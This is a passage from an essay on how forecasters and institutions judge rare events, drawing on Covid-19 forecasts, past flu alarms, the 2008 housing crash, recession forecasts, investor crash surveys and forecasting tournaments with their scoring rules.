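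Low spending on pandemic preparedness seems to have had more to do with how governments valued future deaths, and with benefits that would go largely to other countries, than with a mistaken probability. Fan and colleagues estimated that influenza pandemics cost the world an average of $500 billion a year, including a value for the lives lost. In 2016 a commission set up by the US National Academy of Medicine asked for about $4.5 billion more a year for preparedness. If that money prevented just 5% of the losses, it would save $25 billion a year, so a planner would have to think pandemics more than five times rarer than Fan and colleagues did to judge the spending not worthwhile. No estimate in the table is that far below the others for a similar event. If the planner counted only lost income, which earlier studies put at $80 billion a year, the same 5% would save $4 billion, slightly less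 than the spending.

### Forecasts made in early 2020

By February 2020 the new disease was already known, and forecasters had to judge how far it would spread. Scott Alexander recalled in an April 2020 essay, *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, that on February 20 superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the WHO's count of cases would pass 200,000 within a month. The count was about 76,000 at the time, nearly all in China, and it did pass 200,000 within the month. This is the clearest case in the record of forecasters giving a low probability to an extreme outcome. But China's outbreak was slowing at the time, so forecasters who extended the recent trend would have made the same mistake without finding a pandemic absurd.

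Specialists in modelling disease took the danger more seriously. McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American modellers 13 times between February and May 2020 for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, with about 19 answering each time. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of Covid-19, the modellers' combined forecast put the probability of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year at about 45%. The eventual count was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000.

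The same modellers were much worse at forecasting the following week. In the first four surveys, their median forecast of reported cases was on average 51% too low. Their very wide combined 90% ranges contained the reported count every time, but some narrower ranges from the same surveys did not. In mid-March, their combined 80% range for cases on March 29 ended at 81,500. The reported count was 139,061, higher than the largest number that 15 of the 18 modellers thought possible.

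On March 17, 2020, the forecasting company Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, had a median forecast of about 2.5 million deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021. Krueger's magazine profile of the company gives the official count at the end of that month as 2,818,245. The forecast was impressive for one made a year ahead, but a single success that a company mentions afterwards is weak evidence of its overall accuracy. Official counts also missed many deaths, so the forecast was closer to the reported toll than to the real one.

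Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) questioned 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, nearly all between April 7 and 12, 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, modellers, epidemiologists and doctors. For each of four quantities, everyone gave a best guess, then a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If people are well calibrated, a quarter of their ranges should miss the answer.

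| Quantity at the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that missed | Public's ranges that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 64% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 90% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 43% | 80% |

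Most people's ranges were far too narrow. Members of the public who did well on a numeracy test did only slightly better than the rest. The experts recruited through social media were not a representative sample, and giving a best guess first tends to make people's ranges too narrow.

Forecasts were still too low in May, when forecasters had weeks of data. On May 4 and 5, the American modellers' median forecast for deaths in the United States by the end of the year was 256,000, and the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 197,000. The official count eventually reached 379,705. Both groups' 80% ranges contained that number, with upper ends of 1.2 million for the modellers and 460,000 for Metaculus.

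### Disbelief or ignorance of the growth rate?

The British public thought Covid-19 killed infected British people at more than three times the actual rate, but underestimated the number of infections by a factor of about 25. If they had been unable to believe in an extreme outcome, they should have underestimated the death rate too. Official figures at the time had the same bias, because tests found mainly people who were seriously ill. Someone who believed the daily news would have concluded that the disease was rare and very deadly.

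Forecasts also go wrong quickly if the growth rate is slightly off. Reported American cases rose from 33,404 on March 22 to 139,061 on March 29, doubling about every 3.4 days, partly because testing expanded. A forecast that they would double every five days would have been 37% too low after one week and, if both rates had continued, 84% too low after four. In a German survey from mid-March, the median forecast of deaths by the end of the year proved too low 16 days later.

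Forecasters also did not know how many people already had the virus. The American modellers estimated in March and April that tests had found between 6% and 16% of infections. Later studies put the number of infections in early March at 100 to 1,000 times what anyone estimated then, though these later figures are also uncertain. A forecaster who had the right growth rate but started from such a low estimate would still have predicted far too few infections.

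Most of the recorded errors therefore came from not knowing how widely the virus was spreading. The mid-March surveys are the best evidence. The modellers gave a 45% chance of a quarter of a million deaths, so they plainly did not find that outcome absurd, yet their forecasts of the next week's cases were off by half. Disbelief may have mattered earlier and among other people, but few of those whose decisions counted most in January and February recorded a probability. President Trump was still comparing the virus to seasonal influenza in mid-March, but that does not show whether he had weighed the evidence.

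### Alarms that came to little

Covid forecasts were too low, but forecasts of other epidemics have been too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published predictions for the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven "best case" scenarios were too pessimistic. In both outbreaks the usual mistake was giving too narrow a range, which can exclude a mild outcome as easily as a terrible one.

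The most expensive American false alarm began in February 1976, when a soldier died of swine influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and it had spread among the recruits. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote that it was projected to kill a million Americans that year. In March President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December because there had been about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then.

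In 2009 a different swine influenza virus, H1N1, did cause a pandemic, but a much milder one than planners feared. In August, President Obama's science advisers described a plausible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated about 12,500. Britain's worst case was 65,000 deaths, and an official review counted 457. The British gap is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because a worst case is meant to be unlikely, but the American scenario was presented as plausible. Early reports from Mexico had covered mostly severe cases, which made the virus look deadlier than it was. Forecasters then overestimated deaths by multiplying this high death rate by a large assumed number of infections. In 2020, missing the mild infections led them to underestimate deaths instead, because they extrapolated from the small number of infections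 they could see.

Bird influenza may still cause a pandemic. In March 2024 American officials found the H5N1 virus in dairy cattle, and it went on to infect herds in many states. Nearly half of the roughly 1,000 people worldwide with confirmed H5N1 infections since 2003 have died, although mild cases often go uncounted. Robert Redfield, a former head of the CDC, said in June 2024 that a bird flu pandemic was a question of when, not if. Between the start of the cattle outbreak and the end of 2025, the United States recorded 71 human infections with H5 bird influenza viruses, two of them fatal, and investigators found no sign of spread between people. The absence of a pandemic by then does not refute Redfield, who set no deadline. It is also only weak evidence against a forecast of 5% a year, which implies about a 90% chance of no pandemic in two years.

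### Acting on a small probability

Making the vaccine in 1976 could have been sensible even if a pandemic was unlikely, though the campaign is often told as a story of officials who overrated a remote danger. If the feared pandemic had a 5% chance of happening and would have killed a million people, the average toll was 50,000 deaths. If the vaccine would have prevented half of them, the $135 million worked out at $5,400 per death prevented. Injecting healthy people was a separate decision. By October the danger was lower than it had seemed in March, because no swine influenza outbreak had appeared in the southern hemisphere's winter, and officials could have stored the vaccine and waited. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's study for the government, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for making too little provision to reconsider as evidence came in.

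In early 2020 governments could likewise have acted before they were sure. A 10% chance of a severe pandemic would have justified buying masks and expanding testing in January, though not closing schools. Alexander's essay made much the same argument about ordinary people and journalists, who had treated the lack of proof that a pandemic was coming as a reason to do nothing.

Governments can also change how much they prepare for a pandemic without changing their estimate of its probability. In May 2025 the US government cancelled contracts worth about $766 million with Moderna for an influenza vaccine that would have covered H5N1 bird flu. Officials cited doubts about the vaccine's mRNA technology and gave no new estimate of the chance of a bird flu pandemic.

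## The 2008 financial crisis and the pricing of crashes

Before the American housing crash, bank analysts described such a crash in writing, estimated the losses it would cause and stated how likely they thought it was, whereas few officials put a number on the danger of Covid-19 in January 2020.

The crisis began with subprime mortgages, loans to home buyers with poor credit histories. Banks pooled thousands of them and sold investors bonds that paid out of the borrowers' repayments. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse three years later set off a worldwide panic, estimated what share of the money in one such pool investors would lose under five scenarios for house prices. The losses below come from Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, and the full list of scenarios comes from Gerardi, Lehnert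 and colleagues, *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1–6% |
| Unnamed | Up 8% a year | 15% | 1–6% |
| Base | Growth slowing to 5% a year | 50% | 1–6% |
| Pessimistic | No growth for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

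Prices then fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22% on similar loans. Lehman's analysts had therefore been roughly right about what a crash would do, but much further off about how likely one was. The average of their five scenarios, weighted by the probabilities they assigned, was a price rise of about 5% a year over the next three years. After inflation, American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004.

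The crash is only weak evidence that the analysts' forecast was bad, because the thousands of loans that failed did so for the same reason and so count as one event. It is more informative that the analysts gave a meltdown a 5% probability and then ignored it. Their tables showed that a meltdown would cause defaults even among highly rated bonds, but Gerardi and colleagues found that the analysts spent no time discussing it. A bank with large mortgage holdings has reason to plan for a 5% chance of ruin, so part of this failure was a lack of preparation, which would have been a mistake even if the 5% had been right.

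The worst scenario on the list was also milder than what happened. Three years of 5% falls amount to about 14%, but prices had fallen by roughly 20% by May 2008. The five probabilities add up to 100%, so unless "meltdown" also covered larger falls, the analysts assigned no probability to the actual outcome, as in a fault tree with no branch for "all other problems". According to Gerardi and colleagues, most analysts thought a nationwide fall of 20% was impossible.

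### Why a national fall seemed so unlikely

In a 2013 Econlib post about the Lehman table, the economist Bryan Caplan wondered how experts could work out what falling prices would do to their investments, which he considered the hard question, yet get the easier question of whether prices would keep rising wrong. A reader replied that predicting prices is harder because it means predicting the whole economy, while working out losses for a given path of prices is a modelling exercise.

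Gerardi and colleagues separated the two questions with an equation. If f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time, then

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The growth in foreclosures equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by the change in those prices. One test of whether analysts could have known the sensitivity used models estimated from Massachusetts property records that ended in 2004, then fed in the prices that followed. A model based on the years 2000 to 2004, when prices only rose, accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures among people who bought with subprime loans in 2004 and 63% among those who did so in 2005. Adding data from the 1990s, which included a housing slump in Massachusetts, made the predictions worse, apparently because subprime loans had performed better in those years. Even data from a boom could therefore have warned analysts that falling prices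 would lead to many foreclosures, although the models underpredicted how many.

Most analysts understood how sensitive subprime losses were to house prices, but those at the bond-rating company Standard & Poor's were an exception. In September 2005 the company predicted losses of 5.8% on subprime loans if house prices fell 30% on the coasts and 10% inland. Analysts at one large bank, which Gerardi and colleagues call Bank A, predicted losses more than twice as high in the same scenario.

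Yet Bank A's analysts were also confident that no such fall would come. They called the risk of a national decline "remote", because annual house prices had not fallen since at least 1992 and earlier regional falls had coincided with deep regional recessions. But 13 years is a short record. Even if prices had a 5% chance of falling each year, independently of other years, they would go 13 years without a fall about half the time. Because house prices move in long swings, the record was even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. Analysts at another bank objected at the time that the longer record was misleading too, because it showed no full-year fall since 1975 only if one ignored inflation.

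Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, concluded that banks could have foreseen the danger. Standard statistical models, applied to data from 2005 or earlier, produced scenarios worse than the actual fall in house prices, with probabilities in the range that banks claim to consider. Löffler inferred that risk managers had not used these models or that their bosses had overruled them. This is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand, because anyone who chooses a model after a crash may choose one that would have worked.

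The hedge fund manager John Paulson did make such a forecast. His team noticed that house prices had grown by 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by over 7% a year in the next five years, and calculated that they would have to fall by almost 40% to return to the old trend. The two growth rates alone imply a fall of only about 24%, and inflation could have closed part of that gap without any fall in nominal prices. Still, the calculation showed that a large fall was a serious possibility, and Paulson made $15 billion by betting on one. His success also reflects hindsight selection, since investors who bet against a boom too early and went broke get less attention.

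Economists were arguing about whether houses were overpriced, and Gerardi and colleagues accept that in early 2005 a person could honestly believe that prices would not fall substantially. But an analyst who was honestly uncertain should have given a higher estimate than Lehman's. An analyst who thought the pessimists had a one in three chance of being right, and that a steep fall had a one in three chance if they were, would have estimated 11%.

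### The fall that one model left out

Other analysts, who worked on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), never included a national fall in house prices in their calculations. Banks made each CDO by pooling 90 to 100 of the riskier bonds from different mortgage pools. They then divided it into slices, and the safest slice lost money only after the others had been wiped out. The original mortgage bonds had the same structure, but investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the top-rated ones issued in 2006, compared with about 90% of the top-rated CDO slices from that year.

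Foote and colleagues trace the difference to two groups of analysts. Those who studied mortgage bonds modelled individual borrowers, so they could ask what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. Those who studied CDOs looked at how the underlying bonds had moved together in the past. Prices had not fallen nationwide in that period, so the bonds seemed nearly independent.

Suppose that each of 100 bonds has a 5% chance of failing, and that the safest slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the bonds fail independently, the chance of a loss is about one in 48 million. If they fail only when national house prices fall, and then all fail together, the chance is 5%, even though each bond is as risky as before.

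The two groups sometimes worked at the same bank. Mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the riskier bonds, while UBS issued CDOs made from such bonds and kept many of them. The CDO analysts neglected this risk, but not necessarily because it seemed strange. Their method could not account for an event missing from their data.

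### Improbable or never considered?

Economists disagree about what the work of Foote and colleagues shows. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, conclude from it that the big banks knew a housing crash was possible but irrationally gave it a small probability. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Neglected Risks*, conclude from it that investors never considered a fall as large as the one that happened, so the risk was "entirely neglected".

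Both can be right, because they describe the event differently. Lehman's analysts gave a 5% chance to a fall of about 14%, but the reports that Gerardi and colleagues collected contain almost no probabilities for anything worse. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny had made a narrower claim in an earlier paper, *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility* (2011). They accepted that investors knew prices could fall, but said investors were surprised by how fast prices fell and how badly the fall damaged top-rated securities.

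Their 2015 model explains how a risk can drop out of people's minds during a boom. An investor considers a mortgage that will end either in full repayment or in a loss, and thinks at first that the chance of a loss is 20%. News then arrives in pieces, each good or bad. A Bayesian, meaning someone who changes their mind exactly as much as the evidence justifies, would use the formula

chance of a loss = (0.2 + bad pieces) / (1 + good pieces + bad pieces)

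After three good pieces and no bad ones, the Bayesian's estimate is 0.2/4, or 5%.

The model's investor goes further because of a habit that Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness. People concentrate on the outcome that seems most typical of what they have just seen. In the model, this is the outcome whose probability has risen by the largest proportion after the news. Here the chance of repayment has risen from 80% to 95%, a ratio of about 1.19, and the chance of a loss has fallen from 20% to 5%, a ratio of 0.25, so repayment is the representative outcome. The investor then multiplies the odds of a loss by a factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the investor is a Bayesian, and at δ = 0 the investor ignores the possibility of a loss. If δ is 0.1, the odds of a loss shrink from 1 to 19 to 1 to 190, which is a probability of about 0.5%.

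This investor has nearly forgotten a possibility that began at 20% and still deserved a probability of 5% given the evidence. The investor discounts it because it looks unlike the recent news, which is close to the habit that Yudkowsky described. But a mortgage default isn't bizarre, so the model also shows that people can neglect an ordinary risk.

This mistake leads to too much borrowing. Suppose a mortgage will pay either 100 or 60, and the investor refuses any loan with more than a 1% chance of default. A Bayesian who estimates a 5% chance of a loss will lend only against the 60 that is certain. The investor in the model estimates a 0.5% chance, so he accepts a promise of 100 and pays about 99.80 for it.

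The same habit later produces a panic. Suppose 31 more pieces of news arrive and only one is bad. The Bayesian's estimate of the chance of a loss falls from 5% to 3.4%, and repayment remains the representative outcome. The model's investor puts the chance of a loss at about 0.4%, so the bad news has had no visible effect. Now suppose only 11 pieces arrive, again with one bad. The Bayesian's estimate rises from 5% to 8%. Because a loss is now more likely than before, it becomes the representative outcome, and the investor divides the odds of repayment by ten. The investor's estimated chance of a loss jumps from 0.5% to about 47%, far above the investor's limit of 1%, so the investor will pay no more than 60 for the loan that cost 99.80.

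Events in 2007 and 2008 followed this pattern. Gerardi and colleagues list the titles of one bank's regular updates on house prices. In December 2006 the analysts saw "early stabilization signs", and in September 2007 they announced that prices were near the bottom. The November 2007 title began "UGLY!", and by May 2008 the bank expected prices to fall another 15% within a year. Gennaioli and colleagues point out that investors shrugged off the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in early 2008 and panicked only after Lehman failed. But they designed the model after these events to explain them, so its fit is not an independent test. The 2015 paper does not measure δ, and the value of 0.1 here is only an illustration.

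### Bank shares after lending booms

Baron and Xiong provide a better test because they studied every lending boom in their data, including those that ended without a crash. They followed 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012 and measured how fast bank lending had grown relative to the economy over the previous three years. They then looked at how each country's bank shares performed.

Their reasoning depends on how investors set prices. A lending boom makes a crash in bank shares more likely. If shareholders realise this, they will pay less for the shares, and those who buy at the lower price will earn more on average as compensation for the risk. If they do not, they will pay too much, and their average return will be low.

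In the three years after the largest 5% of booms, bank shares returned on average 37.3 percentage points less than a safe investment would have. Investors with an unusual appetite for risk might accept a small reward for holding bank shares, but they would be unlikely to choose an expected loss. The result also held for 1950 to 2003, which excludes both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

This is strong evidence of excessive optimism, and Baron and Xiong avoided hindsight selection by identifying each boom using only information available at the time. It is less clear that shareholders misjudged the probability of a crash, since they could also have paid too much by expecting too much from the good years. To separate these explanations, the paper compares lending booms with periods when dividends were low relative to share prices, a common sign of general enthusiasm. Both predicted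 poor returns, but only lending booms predicted crashes. However, because booms often happen in many countries at once, the large ones amount to only 19 separate historical episodes.

### Did the bankers know and not care?

Bankers may have understood the danger and ignored it because others would bear the losses. On this account, mortgage lenders and banks earned fees for creating bad loans, then passed the loans on to investors who knew less. If so, the low probability in the Lehman report is weak evidence of how people judge unlikely events, because the analysts had a motive to keep the estimate low.

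The distribution of losses counts against the view that insiders expected a crash. By June 2008, six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses were banks that both packaged subprime loans and owned companies that made them. Executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of the firm's funds that lost heavily on subprime investments. Baron and Xiong cite a study finding that people who worked in mortgage securities bought second homes more aggressively during the boom than comparable people, and did worse as a result. People who expected a crash would not have done this. The bank shareholders in Baron and Xiong's data had even less reason to ignore the risk, since the losses were theirs and they could sell at any time.

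Incentives can also shape what people believe without anybody lying. One reader of Caplan's post remembered that the analysts and columnists who predicted the 2000 collapse of technology shares had lost their jobs or platforms before it happened. Another suggested that realistic probabilities would have ended a very profitable business, and a third noticed that Lehman's probabilities were all round numbers, which suggests that nobody took much care over them. Foote and colleagues accept that the analysts at UBS and elsewhere who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or may have spoken up and been ignored. Incentives could therefore explain why so few people inside the banks challenged the optimistic estimates, but not why bankers risked their own savings on them.

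### Recessions that economists did not forecast

Bank A's analysts also argued against a fall in house prices by pointing out that few economists were predicting a recession. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared private economists' average forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with what happened, counting any year in which a country's economy shrank as a recession. There were 153 recessions in 1,306 cases, a base rate of 11.7%.

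In April of the year before each recession, private economists forecast only five of the 153 recessions. They also forecast eight that never came. When they expected growth, a recession followed in 148 of 1,293 cases, or 11.4%. A forecast of growth therefore gave readers almost no reason to lower their estimate of the chance of a recession. Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund were about as bad. By October of the recession year, private economists had recognised 118 of the 153.

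These forecasts do not show that economists underweight recessions, because they were forecasts of growth, not of the probability of a recession. Suppose the economy grows by 4% in a normal year and shrinks by 2.5% in a recession. An economist who correctly gives a recession a 12% chance should forecast growth of 0.88 × 4% − 0.12 × 2.5%, or about 3.2%. The average forecast made in April of the year before a recession was about 3%, so an economist could make such forecasts every year, miss every recession and still be perfectly calibrated.

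Economists could rarely tell in advance which years would be bad, and they were no better at predicting good ones. When growth was unusually high, their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the same year. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that economists lack information, rather than that they fear harming their reputations by predicting a recession that does not happen. Forecasters who stay close to the average will fail to predict both unusually good and unusually bad years, whether or not they find them absurd.

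### Investors who expect a crash

When researchers ask investors how likely a stock market crash is, their estimates are far too high. Since 1989 the economist Robert Shiller has asked individual and professional investors in America for the probability that, within six months, the market will suffer a one-day fall like that of October 28, 1929 (12.82%) or October 19, 1987 (22.61%). Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller analysed the answers in *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (2016). The median was 10%, against 1.7% in historical data from 1929 to 1988 (NBER, *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead*), and the average was 19% (Chicago Booth, *Why You’re Wrong about a Future Stock Market Collapse*).

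The 1.7% rate comes from two crashes in 120 half-years, which are too few to estimate it precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%, but even 6% is well below the median answer. No fall of that size happened during the survey years, the 54 half-years from 1989 to 2015. The probability of that would have been about 0.3% if the chance of a crash were 10% in each half-year, and about 40% if it were 1.7%. The Dow Jones index did fall by 12.9% on March 16, 2020, but one such day in more than 30 years is still far fewer than investors expected.

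Vivid events seem to raise investors' estimates of the probability of a crash. Investors gave higher probabilities after the financial press drew attention to bad days in the market, and also after earthquakes, which have almost no bearing on share prices. Less money flowed into investment funds when the reported probabilities were high, which suggests that investors took the question seriously.

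These investors overestimated the risk of a crash, whereas the analysts had thought a national fall in house prices impossible. The likeliest reason, as the laboratory experiments suggested, is that the survey named the scenario for them. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) quotes Shiller's question, which mentions the two most famous crashes in American history. Bettors likewise tend to overpay for long shots that a bookmaker has listed. A nationwide fall in house prices had no famous date, and no survey asked the people who bought bank shares in 2006 about one.

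## Forecasting tournaments and the record of small probabilities

Shiller's survey covered every half-year, whether or not a crash followed, so it could show that investors were too fearful. Forecasting tournaments apply the same principle to many subjects. Organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers and score every forecast, including those about events that never happened. This avoids the hindsight selection that weakens histories of attacks and crashes.

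### Events that experts called impossible

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting political and economic forecasts from experts, who typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years of experience in their fields. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the project, that each question offered three outcomes. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed.

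According to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events that experts declared impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not.

The 15% figure shows underweighting. On a scale of tenths, an expert will round a 3% chance down to zero points, so zero points can mean any probability up to about 5%. Even if "nearly impossible" also covers outcomes given one point, outcomes in that category should have happened less than 10% of the time.

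But many of these outcomes must have been ordinary, such as growth landing in a different band or a government losing an election. One of the three outcomes always happens, so an outcome picked at random has a one in three chance. The outcomes that experts dismissed happened less than half as often, so their dismissals contained information, but the experts were much too sure of them.

The two famous figures are largely the same error counted twice. An expert who gives all ten points to one of three outcomes gives none to the other two, and one of those two happens whenever the sure thing fails. If sure things fail 26% of the time, the outcomes given no points will happen 13% of the time on average, which is close to 15%. An expert who was certain of something bizarre would make this mistake as easily as one who was certain of something dull.

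Tetlock's own explanation was about styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, forecast worse than "foxes", who combine many small ones. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as probability theory requires, and hedgehogs by 19%. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, so they could not learn how often events they had called impossible occurred.

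### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also collected forecasts that looked as far as 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list, and also estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes and secessions.

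India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Counting both lists, five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) resolved yes within 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions (23%) did too, including ones that covered Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory and the break-up of Sudan.

The forecasters' 25-year estimates for nuclear weapons were about 6 percentage points too high on average, while their estimates for borders were about 3 points too low at both 5 and 25 years. At 5 years, they gave border changes an average probability of about 7%, and 10% of the changes happened. According to the study, only this five-year shortfall is statistically reliable.

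Part of that shortfall probably comes from the answer scale, which again ran in steps of 10%. The researchers told people to round down to zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zeros. If the estimates that people rounded to zero averaged 3%, rounding would have lowered the average forecast by about 2 points. The forecasters may therefore have been nearly right about borders and even further above the true rate for nuclear weapons.

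They also raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. A constant 10% risk every five years comes to 41% over 25 years, but most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower figures for longer periods than a constant risk implies. The same habit would lead people to underestimate any slowly accumulating danger, whether or not it sounded strange. Here it partly offset the forecasters' tendency to start too high on nuclear weapons.

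Specialist knowledge improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. On average, proliferation specialists put the 25-year probability of proliferation at 72% for countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% for those that did not, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues present the proliferation result as evidence against sceptics who had called long-range geopolitical forecasting impossible, but they accept that they chose easy questions from a calm period of history.

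### How scoring hides the error

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, and the others at 13% and 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73 (lower is better).

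Nobody can tell from the peaceful outcome whether the specialists were right or lucky. If the true risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 28% chance of 25 years without one.

Even when some of the rare events do happen, the usual score barely registers an estimate that was far too low. Suppose that a share p of the events in some class happens, and that a forecaster gives every one of them the probability f. The forecaster's average Brier score will be

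p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for everyone, so only the squared difference between f and p separates good forecasters from bad ones. When f and p are both small, their squared difference is tiny. The table shows the average scores if 5% of the events happen. The logarithmic scores use natural logarithms with the sign reversed, so lower is better for them too.

| Forecast for every event | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
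|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.215 |
| 5% (correct) | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 0.1% | 0.0499 | 0.346 |
| 0% | 0.0500 | infinite |

Suppose a type of dangerous event happens 5% of the time. A forecaster who says 0.1% underestimates the danger by a factor of 50, but their Brier score is on average 0.0024 worse than if they had said 5%. Saying 1% makes the score 0.0016 worse, the same as saying 54% for events that happen half the time. Forecasts of 0% and 10% get the same average score, although a planner would find them very different.

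The logarithmic score separates these forecasters much better, and Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for cataclysms. But to avoid infinite penalties, researchers often replace zeros with a small number. The long-range study used 1%, so its logarithmic scores don't distinguish forecasts of 0% from forecasts of 1%. Also, neither score can penalise a low forecast unless the event happens. If 20 independent events each have a 5% chance, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens, and someone who called them all impossible would then have a perfect score.

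For rarer events, a record without a single occurrence provides even less evidence. If 300 independent questions about rare events all end in "no", we can rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 "no" answers in a row is about 5%. At 0.1% it is 74%, and at one in a million it is almost 100%. The record would therefore give little reason to prefer a forecast of one in a thousand over one in a million, or the reverse, although the two differ by a factor of a thousand.

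### Alarms about American democracy

The clearest evidence that experts overestimate the chance of bad events comes from Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about the state of American democracy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little examined 69 possible events that were plainly bad for democracy and whose outcomes were known, such as post-election violence killing more than ten people. An average of 254 experts judged each event.

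The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%. Even events that experts gave more than a 90% chance happened only 61% of the time. A forecaster who knew the overall rate in advance and gave every event 22% would have earned a Brier score of about 0.17. The individual experts scored 0.20, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

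The experts were more accurate at the low end of the scale. Their forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, and the events happened 3% of the time. If experts had been rejecting alarming scenarios out of hand, the events should have happened more often than forecast. Of the 40 events to which the typical expert gave less than a 50% chance, only one happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023.

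This is good evidence that experts overrated the events on the list, but weaker evidence about very small probabilities. The 3% comes from thousands of individual forecasts about only 69 events, and it includes cases where an expert wrongly gave 5% to something that nearly everyone else expected. One event in 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 13%. The events were also far from independent, since most depended on what one president and his supporters did.

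Political feeling probably contributed to the overestimates. The experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic and forecast only slightly better than chance. Specialists in American politics overestimated probabilities by less than their colleagues, but still by almost 20 percentage points. Little notes that Bright Line Watch asked about too few neutral or positive events to show whether the experts overestimate the probability of all events or only of those they fear. The survey also named each event, which the laboratory experiments found tends to raise estimates.

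### Superforecasters and Metaculus

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year contest among five research teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of them, the Good Judgment Project, whose best performers became the first superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that selecting such people improved accuracy by 25–40% on short-range questions. This average gain is weak evidence about whether events that superforecasters put at 1% happen 1% of the time, because errors in such small probabilities hardly change a Brier score. There seems to be no good public count of how often events happen after superforecasters have given them less than a 10% chance.

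Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found that the site's users were well calibrated, especially at low probabilities, and overconfident mainly about events they thought likely. But events that individual users put at 1% seem to have happened more than 1% of the time.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026) give a reason to expect some forecasts on Metaculus to be too high. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, they separate scheduled events, such as an election, from events that can happen at any time before a deadline, such as the French president dissolving parliament. Metaculus awards points as soon as it knows the answer. A forecaster who correctly expects a dissolution gets points when it happens, but one who correctly expects none has to wait for the deadline. An impatient forecaster therefore gains by exaggerating the chance of a dissolution.

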